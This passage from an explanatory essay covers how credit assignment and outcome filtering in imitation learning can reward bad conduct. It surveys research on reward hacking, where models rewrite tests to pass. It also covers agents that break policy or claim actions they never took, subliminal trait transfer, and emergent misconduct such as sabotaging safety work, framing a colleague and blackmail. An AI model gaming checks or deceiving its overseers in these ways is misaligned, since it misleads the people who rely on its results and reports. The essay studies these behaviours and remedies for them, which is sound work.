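Influence estimates treat demonstrations one at a time, so they can mislead a trainer who removes many at once. Suppose only two drivers show how to get past a broken-down lorry. Removing one driver's demonstrations may change little, because the policy can still learn from the other's, but removing both would leave it with no example. Retraining without both drivers' demonstrations would reveal the loss only if the test includes a broken-down lorry.

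A re-run has a similar limitation, since it tests an action only with the teammates and circumstances of that episode. Both experiments also measure the outcome by the score the trainer chose, so the driver who forces others out of the way can still do well in both.

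## Which conduct does the choice of team score favour?

A trainer could know exactly how much each person and action added to the team score and still copy the wrong conduct, because credit assignment only divides up whatever score the trainer chose.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used three scores in their Tragedy of the Commons game, each based on a different idea of welfare. The first measures conservation by how much of the shared resource is left at the end. The second is the players' total consumption, however unequally they share it. The third is the consumption of the player who consumes least, so it depends only on the worst-off member. Copying the top-ranked demonstrators raised all three scores, but the choice of score affects who ranks at the top.

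Suppose, for example, that two people fish for two seasons in a pond that starts with 12 fish. The fish left after the first season double in number before the second. Four people, who want 0, 2, 4 and 10 fish respectively in each season, fish in every possible pair. If there are too few fish, the pair share them equally, except that nobody takes more than they want. The table gives each person's Exchange Value under the three scores.

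| Fish wanted per season | Fish left at the end | Total catch | Smaller of the two catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −12.00 | 4.67 | 0.67 |

A different person ranks first under each score. A policy trained to leave fish in the pond would copy the person who never fishes, and one trained for total catch would copy the person who always empties it. Two copies of the person who always empties the pond would catch 12 fish, compared with 16 for two copies of the person who wants 4, because always emptying the pond works best with a partner who holds back.

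### A forbidden shortcut

Suppose A earns all 6 points by a shortcut that the rules of the game forbid. The six team scores stay the same, so all three methods still favour A:

- A's Exchange Value is still 4.33, the highest of the four.
- The top half of the episodes is still AB, AC and AD, so A supplies half of the data after outcome filtering.
- A good critic gives the shortcut itself a high advantage, because that is the action that raised the score.

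More precise credit makes this problem worse. Plain cloning takes a quarter of its data from A, but with an Exchange Value threshold of 2, all of it comes from A. Advantage weighting can go further and pick out the forbidden action from everything else A did. If the shortcut had earned nothing, A's teams would have scored 3, 2 and 0, and A would have tied with D for last place at −1.67.

Rule-breaking of this kind is common among AI agents. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three language models as customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The benchmark checked mainly whether a task ended correctly. A language model then reviewed each full record for violations, such as breaking company policy, inventing a price, or claiming to have done something that never happened. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. The models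 succeeded in all four attempts at 18% to 58% of tasks when violations were ignored, but at 2% to 24% when runs with violations were disqualified. Disqualifying those runs also changed the ranking of the models.

These figures overstate how often agents take forbidden shortcuts, because a run also failed the review if the agent left a customer's question unanswered. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) likewise found violations in runs with perfect scores, but one of the most common was messaging the customer and using a tool in the same step, which need not affect the result. A trainer has to decide which violations are serious enough to exclude a record. Intent may matter too, so *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules they understand to do better on a performance target.

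### Better or worse than whom?

Suppose the trainer discovers the shortcut and removes A from the pool. Only the teams BC, BD and CD remain, with scores of 5, 3 and 2.

| Person | Exchange Value with A in the pool | Exchange Value without A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| C | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| D | −3.67 | −2.50 |

C now passes a threshold of zero without doing anything differently, because removing A lowers the average that C is compared with. Adding a second person as productive as A to the original four would raise the average and push B down to −0.5.

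A trainer could avoid this by comparing everyone with a fixed reference group, such as drivers an instructor has judged acceptable. If B and D were the reference group, with an average contribution of 1.5, C would score 0.5 whether or not A was in the pool. But someone must choose the reference group using something other than team scores.

### People whom a ranking undervalues

A ranking can undervalue people who take on harder tasks. If a hospital sends the sickest patients to its best surgeon, a trainer who copies the teams with the fewest deaths would learn mostly from people who treated easy cases.

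People in supporting roles can also get too little credit. Brox and Lechner cite an argument from research on American basketball that players get less credit for improving their teammates' play than for their own. An Exchange Value handles this better because a team score includes the effect of a good pass, whoever scores. It still leaves out help that takes effect after the episode ends. For example, a cook who sharpens the knives at closing time slows down their own team but speeds up the next one. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the game is symmetric, so their method does not distinguish roles such as goalkeeper and striker.

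When the score is a person's opinion, credit assignment also passes on that person's prejudices. Another study cited by Brox and Lechner found that Black footballers in Italy's top league received lower ratings than other players who performed equally well. If a trainer used such ratings as team scores, teams with more Black players would tend to score lower, and an accurate credit-assignment method would attribute the lower scores to those players.

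People with a minority habit can rank low even when the score is objective and everyone is equally skilled. Suppose eight cooks pass each other on the left and two on the right. Any pair with the same habit scores 10, and any mixed pair scores 6 because they bump into each other. Each left-passer gets an Exchange Value of 0.67 and each right-passer −2.67. The right-passers rank last only because they have fewer partners who share their habit. If eight of the ten passed on the right, the ranking would be reversed.

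### Data filters and minority language

The best evidence that filters can favour some groups comes from language models, which first learn by imitating huge collections of text. Developers use automatic filters to remove text that seems toxic or poorly written. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of these filters on web pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language.

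That result is weaker than it looks, because another program chose the texts and often made mistakes. The filter test used texts that this program rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. When native speakers checked texts from a different collection, they found features of it in only 31% of those rated 80% to 90% likely, and in 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the program's mistakes were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a filter should probably remove.

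Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Rejected Dialects* by using paired versions of texts in the two varieties. They tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on the African American versions and often gave those versions lower scores.

Recent filters still treat groups differently. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied four filters and three guardrails, which block harmful text while a model is in use. One guardrail, Qwen3Guard, flagged 68% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 44% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of banned slurs flagged sentences that mentioned cisgender people slightly more often. Two human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged.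 The usual error rate may be lower, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

Toxicity filters may not be the main cause. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that a language model's grasp of a slang term was related to scores from a quality filter but not to scores from toxicity filters. Also, not every filter built on the majority's language penalises other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that filters derived from English ones did as well as native multilingual filters and showed no bias towards English. However, the scores shifted for languages outside the training data, so a single cut-off might remove too much text in some of them.

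Those filters judge texts, whereas an Exchange Value does something closer to ranking people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that rank people by their answers and remove the lowest. The tests used two sets of survey-style answers in which earlier checks had identified the careless respondents (15% and 19% of the total). The methods often removed people who sincerely disagreed with the majority, and removing more than about 5% of people moved the average answer further from that of the genuine respondents. Most careless respondents' answers looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of answering at random.

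EV2BC removes far more people than that, at least half in each of its published tests. It ranks people by results rather than by agreement with others. This should protect a dissenter whose methods work, but it does not protect the two cooks who pass on the right.

### Can a score serve only as a guardrail?

Franzmeyer and colleagues warn that Exchange Values could be misused to judge the individuals in a dataset. Such judgements could be unfair because a driver's value depends on luck and on who else was on the road, and a low value may reflect a difficult route. Mistakenly leaving out one careful driver's records does a trainer little harm, but the driver could lose a job over the same mistake.

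They also answer the objection that one score can't capture everything people want. They intend the score as a guardrail added to imitation. The policy learns most things, such as how to steer or when to signal, by copying people, and the score only excludes those who do harm.

This is a reasonable defence of a lenient threshold. A threshold of −2 removes only D, so the policy learns a mixture of A's, B's and C's habits. At a threshold of 2, the policy copies A alone, and the score has become the target. In the Commons game, the researchers copied only the top tenth of demonstrators, which is hard to call a guardrail. Even a lenient threshold doesn't exclude A's shortcut, because a guardrail based on the score excludes only conduct that lowers the score.

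### Using several scores

A trainer who cares about several things can measure each one and add up the results. In the pond example, adding each person's three Exchange Values gives 1.33 for the person who wants no fish, 2.67 each for those who want 2 and 4, and −6.67 for the one who wants 10, so the two moderate people tie for first. But if total catch counts five times as much, the person who wants 10 comes first with 12, because the added weight on catch outweighs the loss from emptying the pond.

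The trainer can prevent such trade-offs by setting a minimum for each score. If the minimum Exchange Value is zero on each of the three, only the person who wants 4 fish qualifies. This requires no weights, but each extra score excludes more people and increases the risk of excluding a good one by chance.

Minorities may need separate comparisons instead of more scores. The trainer could rank the left-passing and right-passing cooks within their own groups, where each would get a value of zero. The policy would then need an input specifying which habit to follow. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests two related ways to make safety filters treat dialects of English more equally. One uses equal amounts of data from six varieties, which is rarely possible for the less common ones. The other, GroupDRO, focuses training on whichever group the filter currently handles worst, so it can work with less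 data from each minority.

### Hard limits on conduct

Handling the shortcut requires a rule about conduct that no score can outweigh. Cao and colleagues apply such a rule by disqualifying any run that contains a violation, however good the result. In a team, disqualifying whole episodes would remove AB, AC and AD, and with them a third of the data on B, C and D, who may have had nothing to do with the shortcut. Removing only A's records keeps that data, although some of it may show teammates taking advantage of what A did.

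Often nobody has written the rule down in a form that a program can check. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, learn it from a few recordings of conduct to avoid, such as drivers running red lights. They assume that the other recordings all achieve good results but that an unknown share of them break the rules. SafeMIL works as follows:

1. It draws a batch of recordings from the bad examples and another from the unlabelled ones.
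2. It trains a network to give every action a cost, so that the bad batch has a higher total than the unlabelled batch.
3. It clones the unlabelled recordings, giving less weight to those with a high total cost. A trainer could also discard every recording above a fixed limit.

The batches make up for the missing labels. If 30% of the unlabelled recordings are good, a random batch of ten has a 97% chance of containing at least one good recording, compared with 30% for a single recording. Simulated robots trained with SafeMIL broke limits such as a maximum speed much less often than those trained with earlier methods, and earned no less reward. *OSIL* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that is also designed to maximise reward.

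Both methods evaluate the conduct of a single actor. If the bad examples were recordings of whole teams, the network would have to work out which member broke the rule, which is the credit assignment problem again. The network also learns only from the kinds of violation in its examples, so from examples of drivers running red lights it would learn little about a driver who avoids accidents by forcing others off the road.

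### Allowing for difficulty

Football analysts adjust for difficulty by comparing a player's goals with the number expected from the player's chances, as Brox and Lechner did. A striker who scores 5 goals when 3 were expected has shot better than one who scores 6 when 8 were expected. A trainer could likewise compare the accidents at a junction with the number expected for that hour and weather.

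The adjustment can remove credit for skill if people influence how difficult their task is. A good driver slows down before a blind bend, which makes the bend easier. If the trainer adjusts for speed at the bend, the driver gets no credit for slowing down. The trainer should therefore adjust only for conditions that the driver could not have changed, such as darkness or ice.

Allowing for difficulty doesn't necessarily protect minorities either. CrowdTruth, one of the methods Fleisig and colleagues tested, penalises disagreement less on questions where the answer is unclear. It still reduced the variety of answers more than the other two did.

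## Do harmful habits pass through a filter on good outcomes?

A harmful habit can pass through a filter on good outcomes in three ways. A bad act may itself earn the good score. A good result may follow reasoning about how to cheat. Or a trait may reach the learner through data that show no sign of it. The demonstrators in all the experiments below were language models, not people, so applying the results to drivers or footballers takes some care.

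### Cheating that earns a good score

Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could measure it exactly. A model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. It also receives two program files, one with the problem and one with the test that checks the answer, and it can rewrite both. The model can solve the task honestly by filling in the expression, or hack it by making the problem easier or rewriting the test so that everything passes.

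The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is ordinary outcome filtering. o4-mini sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the solutions kept, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

Several smaller models then learned to imitate these solutions, and afterwards they hardly ever hacked. The researchers next trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding them mainly for passing the test. Some began to hack within 100 steps, and two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, did so more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Neither had learned to hack when the researchers used reinforcement learning without the imitation stage.

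Some models were more resistant, with Llama 3.1-8B almost never hacking and Llama 3.2-3B hacking less than 20% of the time. But Llama 3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% when the researchers used 2,000 solutions and made 5% of them hacks, so 100 bad examples were enough to make it hack often if they made up a larger share of the data.

The recorded hacks also influenced how the models cheated. After imitating o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. A smaller Qwen model that discovered hacking on its own during reinforcement learning changed the target number instead.

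A simple calculation shows how a 1.2% share of hacks can grow so much. If hacks always pass the test and honest attempts pass half the time, each round of reward-weighted cloning doubles the odds of hacking, just as it doubled the odds of the safe choice over the gamble. Hacks make up more than half of all attempts after seven rounds and 93% after ten. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, hacks would need 42 rounds to reach half. The calculation leaves out that, in real training, the model also gets better at honest solutions.

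All three ways of assigning credit favour such hacks, as they favoured A's forbidden shortcut. Advantage weighting can be the worst of the three, because o4-mini hacked when it was stuck, which is when the expected score is low. Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem succeed 20% of the time and 5% of the recorded attempts are hacks. The expected score is then 0.24, so a hack has an advantage of 0.76 and an honest attempt has one of −0.04. Outcome filtering raises the hacks' share of the data from 5% to 21%. Advantage weighting also raises it to 21% if β is 0.5, but to 74% if β is 0.2.

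This problem should arise in much the same way with human demonstrators, since it requires only that some of them cheat and that cheating improves outcomes. A footballer who dives to win penalties improves the team's results, and a policy cloned from the winning teams will learn to dive. The 1% figure is less likely to carry over, because it depends on the model and on the reinforcement learning that followed. A policy trained only to imitate the footballers would dive about as often as they do.

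### Honest results with suspect reasoning

A 2025 experiment found that training a model on solutions can make it hack more, even after someone checks every solution and removes all the hacks.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with a set of tests to pass. One test in each set was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. The researchers told it to pass the tests even if that took a special case, and 28% of its solutions were hacks. They generated ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand, which left 146 honest solutions.

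They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions but left out the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they kept the instruction in the training data, it hacked less often.

The researchers blame the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote before each program, because the training data included it too. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered a special case before writing an honest program. Such reasoning is a response to the instruction when the instruction is present, but without it the model learns to reason this way unprompted, and its programs tend to follow from its reasoning.

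Other researchers suggested different explanations in their comments on the work:

- Some hacks may have slipped through the checks. This is unlikely to explain everything, because the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version where nobody had to judge what counted as a hack.
- Filtering may have removed the problems that most invite hacking, leaving solutions that discuss hacking where it was never a natural choice. Selecting from ten attempts reduces this bias, because most problems then have at least one honest solution to keep.
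- Any output written under an instruction may teach the model to behave as if the instruction were there, whatever the output contains.

The data might also contain a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other models on the same solutions. GPT-4o then hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the instruction left in, so a signal specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation. Training on the programs without the reasoning would better test the researchers' own explanation. They agreed this would be valuable but had not done it.

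They also reported that training on the honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks alone. One commenter objected that the training on hacks had kept the instruction, so the comparison changed both the solutions and the instruction.

Recordings of people rarely include their thoughts, so this effect matters most for written records, such as messages between colleagues planning a job. But missing instructions can matter for actions too. If a firm pays its delivery drivers by the parcel, they may follow the car ahead too closely, even on days without an accident. A policy trained without information about their pay would learn this as the normal way to drive. The experiment with GPT-4o-mini is only weak evidence for this analogy.

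Another outcome filter would not help here, because every result is already good. Ranking demonstrators by their contribution may help if the same habits lead to bad results elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time with its instruction, so a score that penalised hacks would rank it below a demonstrator that hacked less. Dropping GPT-4o-mini's demonstrations would remove its suspect reasoning as well as its hacks.

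Advantage weighting could work better still, but only if the trainer applies it before filtering. Suppose 36% of attempts include reasoning about the wrong test, and 60% of those end in a hack, compared with 10% of the others. The overall hack rate is then 28%. If an honest program scores 1 and a hack scores 0, the reasoning has an advantage of −0.32, even when an honest program follows it. An outcome filter lowers the share of attempts with such reasoning from 36% to 20%, while advantage weighting with β = 0.2 lowers it to about 4%. After filtering, however, every remaining attempt scores 1, so every advantage is zero and the weights have no effect.

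### Traits that leave no visible sign

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it:

1. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers.
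2. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a student on the numbers. The student is a copy of the same model, without the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often answers "cat".

The usual explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student started from the same network as the teacher, so the parameter changes that help it reproduce those numbers can also give it some of the preference.

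Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a way to train a large model with fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and adds a small correction to each table of parameters. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change the table. In their experiments, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both transferred less well at much higher or lower ranks, and neither transferred under full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter.

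The effect also depended on details of the prompt. One student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 1% under a prompt that called it Qwen.

Later work supports the finding that transfer is sensitive to the training method, but not the claim that it occurs only with LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the training step size separately for each rank, and transfer then weakened as the rank rose. With about 26,000 lists of numbers, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time after full fine-tuning. These percentages are near the maximum, because Feng and colleagues reported results for the step size that gave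 the strongest transfer in each case. More data strengthened the transfer, as did penalties that kept the parameters close to their original values.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) showed that full fine-tuning can pass on a trait if the teacher's bias is strong enough. Morgulis and Hewitt created the bias by adding a fixed pattern to the teacher's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports little decline at high ranks in a model that handles images as well as text. Training typically made the answer that expressed the trait about 48 times as likely at rank 8 and 31 times as likely at rank 256.

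For human demonstrators, the important question is whether teacher and student must be the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small language models that differed in known ways. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above all the unbiased ones | Median rise in probability among those students |
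|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it is far weaker. Human demonstrators share no parameters with the policy, so the strong form of the effect should not arise with them. It could arise when a developer trains a model on that model's own filtered output, or when a team of agents runs on the same model that will later copy them.

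When the demonstrators are people, a trait that seems hidden is more likely to be just hard to notice. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which preferences passed between different models through ordinary written answers, even after a filter had removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference. On closer reading, people and language models could often still find traces of the preference in the remaining answers.

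Harmful traits can spread between models in the same way as harmless ones, such as a love of cats. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give harmful answers, then had students, which were copies of the original model, learn from them on harmless prompts. The students became more harmful, even when they wrote all the text themselves and the teachers only supplied the probability of each word. Morgulis and Hewitt describe such effects in earlier work as modest, and say that students became generally worse instead of acquiring a particular aim.

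No method based on scores can detect a trait that never affects the score. If a demonstrator who loves cats writes number sequences, an outcome filter keeps them along with everyone else's. Advantage weighting becomes plain cloning because all the sequences score the same. Contribution ranking helps only if the trait lowers the score in some episodes, but then it removes all of that demonstrator's records, including those that look harmless.

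### Does cheating lead to worse misconduct?

In *Countdown-Code*, the habit of hacking tests spread beyond the original task, at least to other programming, which makes it matter more. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. The models also cheated differently on HumanEval, by copying expected answers into their programs, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to rewrite a test.

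Anthropic reported a much wider spread in 2025. Its models learned to hack programming tasks and then also sabotaged safety work and cooperated with malicious users. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four openly available models. Most learned to hack, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. Among the models that learned about the hacks from documents, the worst averaged 12.8% across the misconduct tests. Much of that came from a single test, where it framed a colleague to expand its own role in 65% of attempts. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hacking led to little or no increase in misconduct.

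Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did find a clear increase in misconduct. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests until it hacked nearly every time. Its scores for deception, blackmail and similar misconduct rose as it learned to hack. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

In another attempt, in 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a much wider range of programming tasks with loopholes. Both models hacked often, sometimes on unfamiliar tasks too, but their rates of sabotage and similar misconduct stayed close to zero. The researchers suspect the variety of tasks taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition to cheat. According to one commenter, several earlier attempts to produce wider misconduct had also failed and were never published. If so, the published studies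 overstate how often hacking leads to wider misconduct.

Learned hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but it often doesn't, and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. Jose and Stastny think the spread depends on a link between cheating and other misconduct that models learn from their original training text. A language model trained to imitate people may therefore connect one person's cheating with other things cheats do in books and news reports, while a driving policy trained only on recordings of traffic has no text from which to learn that link.

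### Inspecting conduct as well as results

Removing every hack before the imitation stage was the most effective remedy in *Countdown-Code*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly ever hacked during reinforcement learning, and about 78% of its solutions were correct, the highest rate of any remedy. The hacks were easy to find because a program could compare each answer with the original problem, whereas in football someone would have to watch for dives.

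An imperfect inspection may only delay the problem. In the earlier calculation, catching 90% of the hacks lowers their share from 1.2% to 0.12%. If the odds of hacking still double each round, hacks make up more than half of all attempts after ten rounds instead of seven. The trainer can also inspect conduct during reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues deducted part of the reward for each hack, hacking stayed below 20% and correct solutions kept improving. On HumanEval, the largest penalty reduced cheating from 38% to 15%. A strict instruction not to touch the test stopped the hacking, but the model then solved no problems.

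If the recordings include reasoning, inspection should cover it as well as the final action. Inspection can't reliably catch subliminal traits, because the data in the experiments on those traits had already passed an inspection.

### Removing whole demonstrators

Askin and colleagues conclude that safe training depends on the teacher as well as on the content of the data. That favours removing a suspect demonstrator completely, and only contribution ranking, of the three methods, does this. But it can remove a demonstrator only after they do something that lowers the score or that an inspector notices.

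The number of good demonstrations lost by removing a demonstrator varies greatly. In *Countdown-Code*, removing the only demonstrator would have discarded more than 15,000 honest solutions to get rid of fewer than 200 hacks. In the experiment with the wrong tests, all 146 solutions came from a model under the same bad instruction, so it would have made sense to discard them all and collect new ones from the model without that instruction. A trainer can do the same with people, for example by dropping the shifts when a driver was paid by the parcel and keeping the rest.

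Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that diluting bad records with good ones can hide the harm instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and programs with security flaws. Training on flawed programs alone is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects. When flawed programs made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked for the answers in a format used for computer code.

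Later training on good examples had the same weakness. Askin and colleagues found that training on good data from almost any single subject brought harmful answers close to zero on a broad set of questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good examples, the model still gave harmful answers to prompts that resembled the flawed programs.

### Changing the context of training

If an instruction or incentive shaped what the demonstrators did, the trainer can include it in the training data so that the policy can learn that the conduct belongs to that situation. This happened when GPT-4o-mini trained on honest solutions with the original instruction left in, and it hacked less.

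Inoculation prompting goes further by stating in the training prompt that the bad conduct is acceptable on this task. The developer leaves this statement out when the model is in use. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still learned to hack, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never hacked. The UK institute's study found no measurable benefit, though Golechha and colleagues agree that its low rates of misconduct and wide error bars make that result hard to interpret. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once the statement was removed, but the model solved fewer problems than it did with penalties or clean data.

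The statement has to be present during training. Before training, Jose and Stastny also gave Llama-3.3-70B about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model's answers then favored hacking, even under challenge, but after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than a model that had not been given the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

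Inoculation can also leave the model with a trigger for the misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the original statement could bring the misconduct back, even when their meaning was the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the model learned from its own output or when the training data included reasoning.

A trainer who has diluted or relabelled bad records should test the policy in situations like the ones in those records. For example, a policy trained on drivers who were paid per parcel may drive well on an open road, so the test should include a late delivery and a slow car in front.
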